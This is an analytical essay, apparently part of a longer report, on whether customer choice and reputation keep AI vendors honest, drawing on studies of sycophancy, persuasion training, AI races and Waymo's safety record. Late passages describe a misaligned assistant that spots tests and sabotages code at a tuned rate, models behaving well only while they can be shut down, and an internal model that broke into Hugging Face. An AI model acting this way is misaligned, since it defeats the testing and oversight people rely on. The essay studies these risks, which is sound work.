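- People would build such systems even if they made no money. Google DeepMind's MuZero, which taught itself to play board games, came from an interest in science and impressive demonstrations.

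The optimist replied that making products highly reliable would solve much of the alignment problem. The sceptic thought reliability could make things worse, since a coup is more dangerous when the plotters are competent. The optimist expected agents built from many narrow components, each with limited information and access, while the sceptic expected a single general system that could work out almost anything for itself.

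### Evidence on what users and audiences reward

Several experiments have tested whether people prefer a pleasant assistant to an accurate one, though none can yet show whether customers would buy a system that was secretly planning a coup. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was the default with no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, one was gently supportive, and one agreed with users even at the expense of the facts. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most agreeable 9%.

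Almost 400 people then used one version each, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used. Naveed and Fain contrast these ratings with an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI.

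In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected from random choice. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model behind them more.

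These studies measure ratings and choices in short sessions, not purchases. The optimists can also point to Naveed and Fain's finding that participants rated the two flattering versions no higher than the default. Competition for approval may therefore reward a model that gives in too easily without rewarding extreme flattery.

Training a model to win customers can also make it less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. With one training method, Meta's Llama model won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained self, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Human judges also preferred the trained model's pitches, by 520 choices to 405. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in the other model's social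 media posts but fell in Llama's. Although the models were told to stay truthful, harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, but many of the increases were small.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. Their models played prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court and were rewarded almost entirely for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Against a stubborn juror, they invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six afterwards. They also invented more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do. Honest tactics such as logical argument also worked on the juror, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones.

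The trained models also became worse at recognising what they had made up, so a developer that relied on its model to check itself could miss the problem. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining guidance on honest tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonesty. A developer can therefore limit the damage, but only if it measures dishonesty, which its customers may never notice.

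### When future sales stop mattering

Suppose a seller has no wish to flatter or deceive and responds only to profit. If a unit costs $10 to make well and $6 to make badly, the price is $12 and the discount factor is 0.9, cheating gains the seller $4 now and forfeits future profits worth $18. But that $18 is at stake only if the seller expects to keep selling indefinitely.

If everyone knows when the last sale will be, the arrangement fails from the start, because the seller will cheat in the last period and so has nothing to protect in the one before, and so on back to the first. An uncertain end is less damaging. At a price of $12, honesty is still more profitable than cheating as long as the chance of the business ending in any given period is below about 26%.

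An uncertain end is less damaging. At a price of $12, honesty still pays as long as the business has less than about a 26% chance of ending in any given period.

The seller may also know more than its buyers about its future sales. *Private information about reputation* (Bongaerts, 2015) models sellers that sometimes learn privately that their market is about to shrink. In the example, a seller that charges $12 and learns that its sales will halve has $9 to lose, so it stays honest. It cheats only if sales will fall by more than about 78%. But a seller that charges the lowest honest price, $10.44, has only $4 to lose, so any expected fall is enough to make it cheat. Buyers would have to pay about $10.89 all the time to keep the seller honest when it expects sales to halve.

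Competition makes the problem worse because it pushes the price towards that minimum. Bongaerts finds that buyers may do better to tolerate occasional cheating than to pay the higher price, especially if market declines are rare but severe. Barriers that keep new sellers out also make cheating more likely. Sellers expect to profit from cheating later, so they charge less in the meantime, which makes buyers less willing to pay extra for guaranteed quality. A warranty that is easy to claim on would fix the problem.

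An AI vendor could easily have private knowledge of this kind. It might know that its largest customer is leaving, or that a rival's next model will be much better than its own.

### Adding a race

Now suppose the vendor is also racing to build a far more capable system, and winning would be worth $200 for each unit it now sells per period. A shortcut, such as skipping some safety tests, raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. That adds an expected $20 to the $4 it gains by cheating. The $24 total exceeds the $18 it forfeits, so it takes the shortcut even though every customer will find out and leave. Any prize above $140 would have the same effect.

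Buyers could make the vendor honest again by paying about $12.67 instead of $12, if they knew how much it stood to win. The vendor might also need its customers in order to win, since their payments help fund its research. If losing them cut its chance of winning by more than three percentage points, it would again do better by being honest.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a race between the United States and China. Such a race would leave less time for alignment research and draw money and people away from it. Officials who feared that the winner could gain a decisive advantage might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

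In a laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind also led people to take more risks by choosing unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players could not reason backwards from a known last round.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a race between three AI developers. A catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all three, but each has a better chance of a commercial prize if it arrives earlier. Each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. In the model, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the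 same pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%.

The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the chance to about 4%. Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a rule for all. If one of the three slows to the coordinated pace, the others slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

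In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, audits could lower the risk by making developers spend more on safety, but developers would respond by racing faster. The model leaves out the money developers earn from customers while they race, so it can't show whether repeat business would slow them down.

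### Harm that falls on outsiders

Some harms would remain even if buyers knew everything about a product's quality. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 per user a month and prevents $10 of expected harm, of which $1 would fall on the user and $9 on strangers. The safeguard is worth having, but a user who cares only about her own losses will pay at most $1 more for it, so a vendor that adds it and charges $2 more loses her to a rival that doesn't. Ratings and certificates would not change her mind, because she already understands the product.

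El and Zou make the same point about disinformation and deceptive marketing. The public is usually harmed, and the organisation using the AI pays only if a court holds it liable. A candidate whose AI system wins votes by spreading falsehoods has no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face harmed a company that had not bought the product at fault. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but could have been much worse if the models had attacked a hospital or a power grid. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the intrusion was mainly the work of a highly capable research model used only internally. OpenAI had not put that model on sale, so customers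 could not have refused to buy it.

Optimists such as Hanson would use liability law and insurance to deal with harm to outsiders, so they concede that buyers' choices alone will not prevent it.

### Users who trust more and check less

Good conduct can also weaken the pressure that produced it, because users who come to trust a developer stop checking. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this with simulated users and developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. Each developer's products are either always safe or always unsafe. Some users always adopt AI and never check it, some never adopt it, and some check every time and leave if the product is unsafe. Others check every time at first, but only a quarter of the time after three good or three bad experiences in a row.

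Three outcomes can last:

| Long-run outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Developers offer unsafe AI and nobody uses it | Unsafe AI leaves its users worse off than no AI |
| Developers offer unsafe AI and everybody uses it | Unsafe AI still benefits its users, and the penalty for supplying it is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Developers offer safe AI and everybody uses it | The penalty for unsafe AI is larger than the cost of safety |

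If a product harms only outsiders, its users have no reason to leave, so it would meet the first half of the second condition. Only the penalty could then make developers choose safety.

If the penalty is too small, users have to keep checking. In the main example, a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.1. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but an average of only 0.39 per round from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first of ten rounds. If everybody uses AI, unsafe development is more profitable only when more than about 89% of users never check, so checking by about 11% of users is enough to protect the rest.

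The minority who check may not last, because checking costs money and turns up nothing while products are safe. When a check was cheap in the simulations, developers stayed safe. At a cost of 0.5, an eighth of what a safe product is worth to a user, users and developers cycled through trust, cheating and renewed checking. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe products, and users then gave up on AI. Safe development lasted longer in a version where users and developers learned by trial and error, but it still collapsed when a check cost 2.

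Bashir and colleagues conclude that safety requires affordable checks as well as meaningful penalties. Their model makes checking easier for users than it would be in practice. A check always gives the right answer, whereas the accountancy firm would need a specialist to spend twenty minutes on each one. Developers also never change their conduct, so the first check exposes an unsafe one, and the model leaves out developers that behave well until users trust them and then cut corners.

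### The optimists' replies

Optimists can answer the argument about races by denying that one company will win everything. Gan's model shows how much this matters:

| Three developers, 75% risk at full speed | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving first matters twice as much as in the main case | 15 | 81% |
| Main case | 18 | 75% |
| Arriving first matters half as much | 29 | 49% |
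| Arriving first does not matter | 55 | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all | 69 | 6% |

OpenAI's share of the market for business customers halved between 2023 and mid-2025, so that market does not currently look like a race with one winner. Sceptics reply that a far more capable system could give its owner a much more lasting lead. In Gan's model, even if arriving first brings no advantage, the chance of catastrophe is twice what it would be under a common rule, because each developer ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

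A second reply is that near misses lead companies to spend more on safety. A 2026 essay on an online forum argued that when companies do too little, visible accidents alarm customers, governments and the companies themselves, and spending rises. It gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. OpenAI signed the White House accord about two months after disclosing the break-in, and in November it invited four outside organisations to assess its safety work. Both steps fit the argument, though the company may have had other reasons for them.

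The essay's author does not find this very reassuring, because the correction works only while AI systems are too weak to take over. A failure after that point would come too late to serve as a warning. The author also worries that safety work that prevents only small, visible accidents could delay justified alarm about larger dangers.

Other optimists hope that competition can protect users even if no company makes a well-aligned model. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a user who consults several misaligned models can do about as well as with one perfectly aligned model. This holds if some weighted average of the models' goals, plus or minus a constant, is close to the user's own.

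They give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A cures 80% of patients and drug B cures 60%. Each company's model scores a cure at 1 and adds 0.3 for a prescription of its own drug. Company B's model therefore ranks B above A, by 0.9 to 0.8. But averaging the two models' scores gives 0.95 for A and 0.75 for B. Each average is the drug's cure rate plus 0.15, so the companies' biases cancel out and the drugs are ranked as the doctor would rank them.

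The proof considers what would happen if any one model switched to telling the doctor everything she needs. In equilibrium, no model would gain by switching, so the switch would not better serve the weighted average of their goals either. That average is close to the doctor's goal, so she must already be doing almost as well as full honesty would allow.

Collina and colleagues also tested the condition on public opinion surveys. A weighted mix of language models' answers matched people's opinions better than any single model's did. This suggests that, at least for opinions, meeting the condition is easier than aligning any one model.

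The condition fails if every model shares the same bias. If all the drug companies' models favour prescribing more drugs than patients need, no average of them removes that bias. The same is true if every developer trains its assistant to please users. The proof also assumes that the user knows how each model behaves before she decides how to use it, but after a month the accountancy firm still could not tell the guesser from the abstainer. The theorem concerns only the user's own goals, so models that serve her perfectly could still harm other people.

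## Can experience reveal rare, delayed or correlated failures?

Users spotted the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the fault turned up in ordinary conversations and anyone could recognise it. A fault that appears once in a hundred thousand uses, or does its damage a year later, gives customers much less evidence. Optimists think a large enough crowd of customers will still find such faults in time to make hiding them unprofitable, while sceptics think sellers will usually get away with it.

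### The price of honesty when cheats often escape

In the earlier example, where good quality costs $10, poor quality costs $6 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, a price of $10.44 keeps the seller honest because every buyer hears about cheating by the next period. Suppose instead that buyers find out with probability *q* in each period in which the seller cheats. Cheating for one period still gains c_H − c_L, but the seller now loses its future profits only with probability *q*. Honesty pays if

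qδ(p − c_H)/(1 − δ) ≥ c_H − c_L

so the lowest honest price is given by

p ≥ c_H + (1 − δ)(c_H − c_L)/(δq)

The minimum is the same for a seller that plans to go on cheating until somebody catches it.

Now suppose discovery is certain but takes *T* periods. The seller pockets the saving *T* times before it loses its customers, and the condition becomes

p ≥ c_H + (c_H − c_L)(1/δ^T − 1)

| How buyers find out | Lowest honest price |
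|---|---|
| Certainly, after one period | $10.44 |
| 50% chance per period | $10.89 |
| 10% chance per period | $14.44 |
| 1% chance per period | $54.44 |
| Certainly, after three periods | $11.49 |
| Certainly, after four periods | $12.10 |
| Certainly, after twelve periods | $20.16 |

At a price of $12, cheating pays once the detection probability falls below about 22%, or once discovery takes more than three periods.

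These limits depend heavily on the seller's patience. If a period is a month, a seller with a δ of 0.9 values a dollar a year from now at 28 cents, while one with a δ of 0.99 values it at 89 cents. With the higher δ, at $12, the seller stays honest as long as buyers have a 2% chance each month of catching it if it cheats, or are certain to catch it within 40 months. Optimists can therefore hope that a developer planning to be in business for decades will behave well even if its customers are slow to notice problems.

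Even a patient seller can gain by skipping tests for very rare faults. Suppose the accountancy firm checks twenty of its assistant's answers a month, and skipping a safety test would cause a fault in one answer in 10,000. The firm has a 0.2% chance of seeing the fault in any month. At $35 per user, the abstainer's vendor has future profits of $45 per user at stake, so its expected loss from exposure is 9 cents per user, and it gains by skipping any test that costs more than that. With a δ of 0.99, this threshold rises to about 99 cents.

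### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the firm has checked *n* answers and found none false. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^n. Statisticians usually reject a rate that would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time, and (1 − f)^n equals 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three: if there have been no failures in *n* independent uses, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*.

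If the firm checks 300 answers and finds none false, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are false. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 10,000 are false, it would have to check 30,000 answers without finding a false one. At twenty minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work, or about five years for one person. If the checkers recognise only one false answer in ten, they need to check ten times as many answers.

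The rule of three assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose an AI product has handled a million requests without a failure, but they fall into 1,000 types of situation with 1,000 requests each, and the product either handles every request of a given type or fails them all. The million requests then amount to 1,000 independent tests, and the rule limits the failure rate to about 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million.

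Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If the average correlation between the failures of any two uses is ρ, then *n* uses carry about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example ρ is only 0.001, and a million uses count as about 1,000. Ten million uses with the same correlation would also count as about 1,000, because the formula never gives more than 1/ρ. When failures cluster less neatly than in this example, the effective sample size is only a rough guide to what a clean record can rule out.

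The formula follows from an expression for the variance of total losses. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay written for a risk-management prize, applies that expression to employees who rely on the same AI system. Hatmi simulated an organisation of 200 people in which 8% of quarters are crises, when conditions are hard and AI is least reliable. Unmanaged use of AI cut average errors by 38% but raised the worst quarterly losses by 56%. These figures come from the simulation's assumptions and do not describe any real company. A manager in such an organisation would have a 72% chance of seeing no crisis in the first year, and would then probably conclude that AI had simply made things better.

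Software has already had correlated failures. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 78 minutes, and Hatmi quotes an estimate that it cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. The computers' earlier reliability gave no warning, because the update was new to all of them. Insurers fear such failures because one fault can bring thousands of claims.

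Customers will almost certainly notice a failure on that scale once it happens, so a seller that expects its hidden fault to come out this way has a strong reason to look for it first. This helps only if customers and the seller can survive the first disaster.

### Markets that learn only from bad news

When failures are rare, customers learn little about quality in most months and occasionally get very bad news. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) models how firms behave in such a market. A firm's product quality is either high or low, and it stays the same until a random shock, such as a change in technology, makes the product obsolete. Quality after the shock depends on how much the firm was investing when the shock hit. Buyers never see the investment, and the firm's reputation is their estimate of the chance that its quality is high.

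In the bad-news version, high-quality and low-quality products work equally well nearly all the time. Occasionally a low-quality one breaks down in public, which proves that its quality is low and destroys the firm's reputation. Investing in quality is therefore a kind of insurance, and a firm with a better reputation has more to insure. Suppose that thorough testing costs a vendor $3 per customer and reduces the risk of exposure by five percentage points. Testing saves a well-regarded vendor with future profits of $100 per customer an average of $5. It saves a vendor with a poor reputation and $20 at stake only $1, so that vendor doesn't test.

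Firms above some threshold of reputation therefore invest and become more respected, while those below it do not invest and lose reputation. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 10*, a set of MIT teaching slides, adds that a firm below the threshold can sometimes climb past it through a lucky run without a breakdown, and then start investing. Under some conditions a range of thresholds is possible, depending on what buyers expect.

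This is fairly reassuring about the most prominent AI developers and worrying about obscure resellers. But Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn get the opposite result when buyers learn from occasional breakthroughs that prove a product's quality. In that case, firms invest while their reputation is low and cut back once it is high. AI buyers probably learn about capability mostly through breakthroughs and about reliability mostly through breakdowns, so a developer that has just impressed everyone could be under little pressure to invest in capability but a lot of pressure to invest in reliability.

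### Reputations that fade

In the bad-news model, one breakdown is enough to show that the vendor has been careless. Most AI failures are less conclusive. Even the abstainer gives 10 false answers a month, so a customer who meets one cannot tell whether the vendor has been careless.

Suppose a careful vendor's product fails in 1% of months and a careless vendor's in 5%. If buyers think a vendor is equally likely to be either type, one failure cuts their confidence that it is careful from 50% to 17%. If a long run of success has made them 99% confident, the same failure lowers that only to 95%. A vendor with an excellent reputation can therefore relax without losing much. Wolitzky uses this idea to explain a 2001 result by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson. In their model, firms whose competence never changes cannot sustain high effort in the simplest kind of equilibrium, because a firm that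 always worked hard would eventually become so well regarded that it could safely stop.

In 2004 Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved a more general result. When buyers see a firm's conduct only through noisy results, an ordinary firm cannot permanently maintain a false reputation for unfailing care. If it cheats now and then, it fails more often than a careful firm would, and buyers gradually work out what kind of firm it is. If it never cheats, buyers come to expect good conduct from ordinary firms too, so they attribute failures to bad luck and the firm no longer has a reason not to cheat.

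This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's finding that a patient firm can earn nearly as much as if its promises were binding. Their result concerns total profit, most of which a firm can earn before its reputation fades. A reputation also fades most slowly when failures are rarest, because the evidence builds up slowly. An AI vendor with a good name and a fault that appears once in a million uses could benefit from its reputation for many years.

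### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars show how much experience it can take to establish that an AI system is safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to do this. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

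Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes this figure on its safety page but does not report deaths separately there, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over the same distance.

Less severe crashes are common enough to judge. The table uses Waymo's figures for crashes per million miles and adds the distance a fleet with no such crashes would need to drive to show that it matches human drivers.

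| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same areas | Clean miles needed to match them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 14 million |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for luck, a count that low would be unlikely if Waymo's true average were above about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than for human drivers.

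*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo did slightly worse than humans in Austin, though on a small sample. The institute still relied on Waymo for the mileage.

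### The closed lanes

All of this evidence concerns city streets. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because its cars have not driven enough miles on them. A serious fault appeared on freeways.

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April 2026, its safety committee began reviewing an incident in which a car had driven into a closed construction zone, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and reported a recall in June. The recall covered up to 3,871 vehicles, according to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 incidents by then.

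Waymo changed its software and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars then entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. Three cars drove into the same closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and the video spread widely (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but still had no final fix at the end of November.

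Every car had the fault because they all ran much the same software. A larger fleet would have driven more miles but provided little more independent evidence about how that software handles a closed lane. The public also cannot work out how often the fault occurred, because it knows the number of incidents but not the number of freeway miles.

Waymo says that none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, which is reassuring but weak evidence. At least three of the eleven autumn incidents were not independent, and even eleven independent incidents without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 24% each time a car enters a closed lane.

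Both optimists and sceptics can cite this case. The recall came about two months after the April incident, which is within the three-period limit for a $12 product if a period is a month, and no injuries have been reported. But the first fix did not work, and customers had little to do with the outcome. The company's own committee reviewed the spring incidents, federal law required the company to report the defect, and a state agency with power over its permit stopped the service. Passengers were still taking more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

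### Why most AI products have no such record

Waymo's record on city streets is informative because its miles are counted, crashes are hard to miss, federal rules require the company to report them, and there is a human crash rate to compare it with. If any of these were missing, the record would be much less informative.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the crash counts for Cruise and Zoox are good or bad, because neither company publishes how far its cars have driven. IIHS identified 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles that people would probably have reported to the police. Driverless car companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

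The accountancy firm's AI assistant lacks all of these features. Only the vendor knows how many questions its customers have asked, a made-up tax rule leaves no visible damage, and no law requires anyone to report it. Nobody knows how often human accountants get the same questions wrong, either.

In some uses, experience reveals failures only partly. An AI agent that issues refunds leaves a record of each transaction, so its owner can count both the transactions and the mistakes, although nobody has to publish the counts. Bugs in AI-written code often show up when the program runs, but a security hole may stay hidden until an attacker finds it.

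Hiring software may be the hardest case. A rejected applicant rarely learns why, and the employer never sees how well that person would have done. Changing vendors might not help. Hatmi cites research in which five major language models assessed 361,000 CVs and showed very similar biases. An employer that compared two of them would see agreement and might mistake it for accuracy.

### Pooling what customers know

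The optimists' best reply is that customers can pool what they find. Suppose each business customer has a 0.1% chance of noticing a particular fault in a month. One customer alone would take decades to notice it, but if 1,000 customers share what they find, the chance that at least one notices is 63% a month. About 250 customers are enough to reach the 22% that keeps the $12 seller honest. A vendor with 100,000 customers should find it very hard to hide such a fault if those customers share what they find.

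Pooled logs and incident databases are meant to get buyers to share their experiences, and they need not be elaborate. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) studies markets where buyers see only whether a purchase turned out well, and even honest sellers sometimes disappoint. If buyers value good quality enough relative to its cost, publishing only a seller's most recent rating encourages honesty just as well as publishing its whole history. When some buyers don't report, the best policy is to treat silence as a good rating, though buyers must then value quality more highly relative to its cost to make the most honest outcome possible.

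A long record therefore matters more for measuring risk than for disciplining sellers. Prompt reports can deter a seller whose costs and failure rates everyone already knows, as Dellarocas assumes, but they are less useful for working out how dangerous a new AI system is.

The pooling calculation also assumes that customers can recognise the fault and miss it only by chance. If none of the 1,000 accountancy firms can tell a made-up tax rule from a real one, their chances of noticing are not independent, and sharing their logs gains them almost nothing. A specialist who checked a random sample of the pooled answers would find far more of these errors. The vendor is usually best placed to collect that sample but has a reason not to.

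Raw incident reports also need a lot of cleaning. IIHS discarded hundreds of duplicate records and about a quarter of the reported crashes before comparing driverless cars with human-driven ones, and only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes on public roads were serious enough that a person would have reported them. An AI incident database would need similar cleaning, and what counts as an AI incident is much vaguer than what counts as a crash. If the database also didn't record how often each product was used, the most popular product would look the most dangerous.

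AI vendors can run millions of tests overnight, an advantage over car makers, though Waymo does something similar with simulations. Waymo reports that when it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the driver who started each one with its software, the software avoided them all. If a computer can mark the answers, an AI vendor's tests can supply the 3 million failure-free trials needed to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. But if the tester wrote them from 1,000 templates, they may count for little more than 1,000 trials.

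### Measuring the detection probability

Nobody seems to have measured *q* or *T* for any AI product, although it should be possible. Auditors and researchers regularly find faults in products already on sale. For each fault, someone with access to the vendor's records could establish when it first appeared, when a customer first complained, and when customers in general heard about it. If customers usually found the faults first, and within a few months, the optimists would be right about that kind of product. If only audits found most faults, buyers would have to rely on auditors.

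A vendor could also plant harmless errors at a known rate, with its customers' consent, and see how many they report. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images. To show outsiders whether failures are correlated, the vendor would need to record the date, software version and type of task for each one. Waymo could start by publishing its freeway miles.

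None of this would reveal a fault that has not yet happened to anyone.

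## Does a good record predict how more capable models behave?

Vendors replace their models every few months. By the time the accountancy firm has a long record for its AI assistant, the assistant will probably run on a more capable model, and the firm may have given it new powers, such as filing tax returns. Optimists think the old record is a fair guide to the new model, because bad tendencies would already have shown. Sceptics worry that a model may behave well only until it is capable enough to gain by behaving badly.

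### What a clean record does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, makes the disagreement precise. You multiply the starting odds between two explanations by how many times as likely the evidence is under the first as under the second.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a system is sound and a 20% chance that it has a flaw that will do harm once the system is more capable. The system then handles a million uses without a fault. If a flawed system would also have behaved perfectly so far, the clean record is equally likely either way, so the buyer should still think there is a 20% chance of a flaw. The same would be true after a billion clean uses.

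Now suppose that a flawed system slips once in every 100,000 uses. Its chance of getting through a million uses without a slip is about 1 in 22,000, so the odds rise to about 88,000 to 1. (This assumes that the uses are independent and that somebody recognises a slip.)

The dispute is therefore about whether flawed systems slip early. A buyer who is unsure can assume that some flawed systems slip once in 100,000 uses and the rest never do. The table shows how worried she should still be after a million uses without a slip.

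| Share of flawed systems that slip early | Chance that a system with a clean record is flawed |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |
| All | 0.001% |

Collecting more clean uses barely changes these figures, because the systems that slip have nearly all dropped out by then.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) work through a similar case in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it passes them all. A misaligned assistant would want to plant security holes, and the company starts out thinking the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant plants holes in 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested, passing all the tests cuts the odds that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant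 can tell tests from real use, it behaves well during the tests, so passing them is no evidence that it is aligned.

Suppose instead that the assistant acts strategically but cannot tell tests from real use, and must therefore sabotage both at the same rate. It gains nothing if the company never releases it, so its best plan is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. That gives it about a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it plants about ten security holes in its first 10,000 real uses. Passing lowers the estimated chance that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to about 27%, but the tests still catch most misaligned assistants and limit how often the others sabotage tasks.

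Whether extra tests help also depends on whether the assistant can recognize real use or only tests. If real use often contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, a misaligned assistant can behave perfectly until it sees one, and no number of tests will catch it. If only tests contain unmistakable signs that they are tests, it does best to misbehave whenever it sees none, so a realistic test can catch it.

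Products without AI have also behaved one way in testing and another way later. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them after a firmware update, on a timer set months ahead. A buyer who tried the printer for a week would have found nothing wrong.

### Why testing an AI system differs from crashing a car

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research. A test crash shows fairly well what a real crash would do. Faulty steering usually shows up on quiet roads, and when it doesn't, the worst result tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why AI could be different.

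- **The Lance Armstrong problem.** Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while officials caught many of his rivals doping. Investigators later found that he had doped throughout his career and hidden it unusually well. If a developer changes its training and then sees less deception, the model may have become more honest, or better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught.
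- **The King Lear problem.** Lear's daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit his kingdom, and showed their contempt once they had it. A system might likewise behave well for as long as people can switch it off, and nobody can safely test how it would behave when they can't.
- **The lab mice problem.** The systems available for study may be too weak to show the behaviour that researchers worry about, much as mice are an imperfect guide to human medicine.
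- **The first contact problem.** Even if researchers manage to make systems with roughly human abilities safe, their methods could fail on systems far beyond that, and fail without anyone noticing.

The first two are reasons to think a flawed system could produce the same record as a sound one. The other two concern how well any record predicts the behavior of a different system.

Karnofsky borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra that combines all four. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and a trial to choose. The accountancy firm is a little better off than the child, because it can have a specialist check some of the work.

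The lab mice problem has eased since Karnofsky described it. In 2022 few AI systems deceived their supervisors in ways worth studying, and he wanted researchers to deliberately build some that did while the stakes were low. By 2026 developers were finding deception in models they had not designed to deceive.

### The case that bad systems slip early

Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* quotes Hanson's view that an AI system's values are "constantly revealed in typical AI behaviors". He also holds that unusual situations test those values further. In the table above, his view corresponds to a share of flawed systems that slip early close to 100%.

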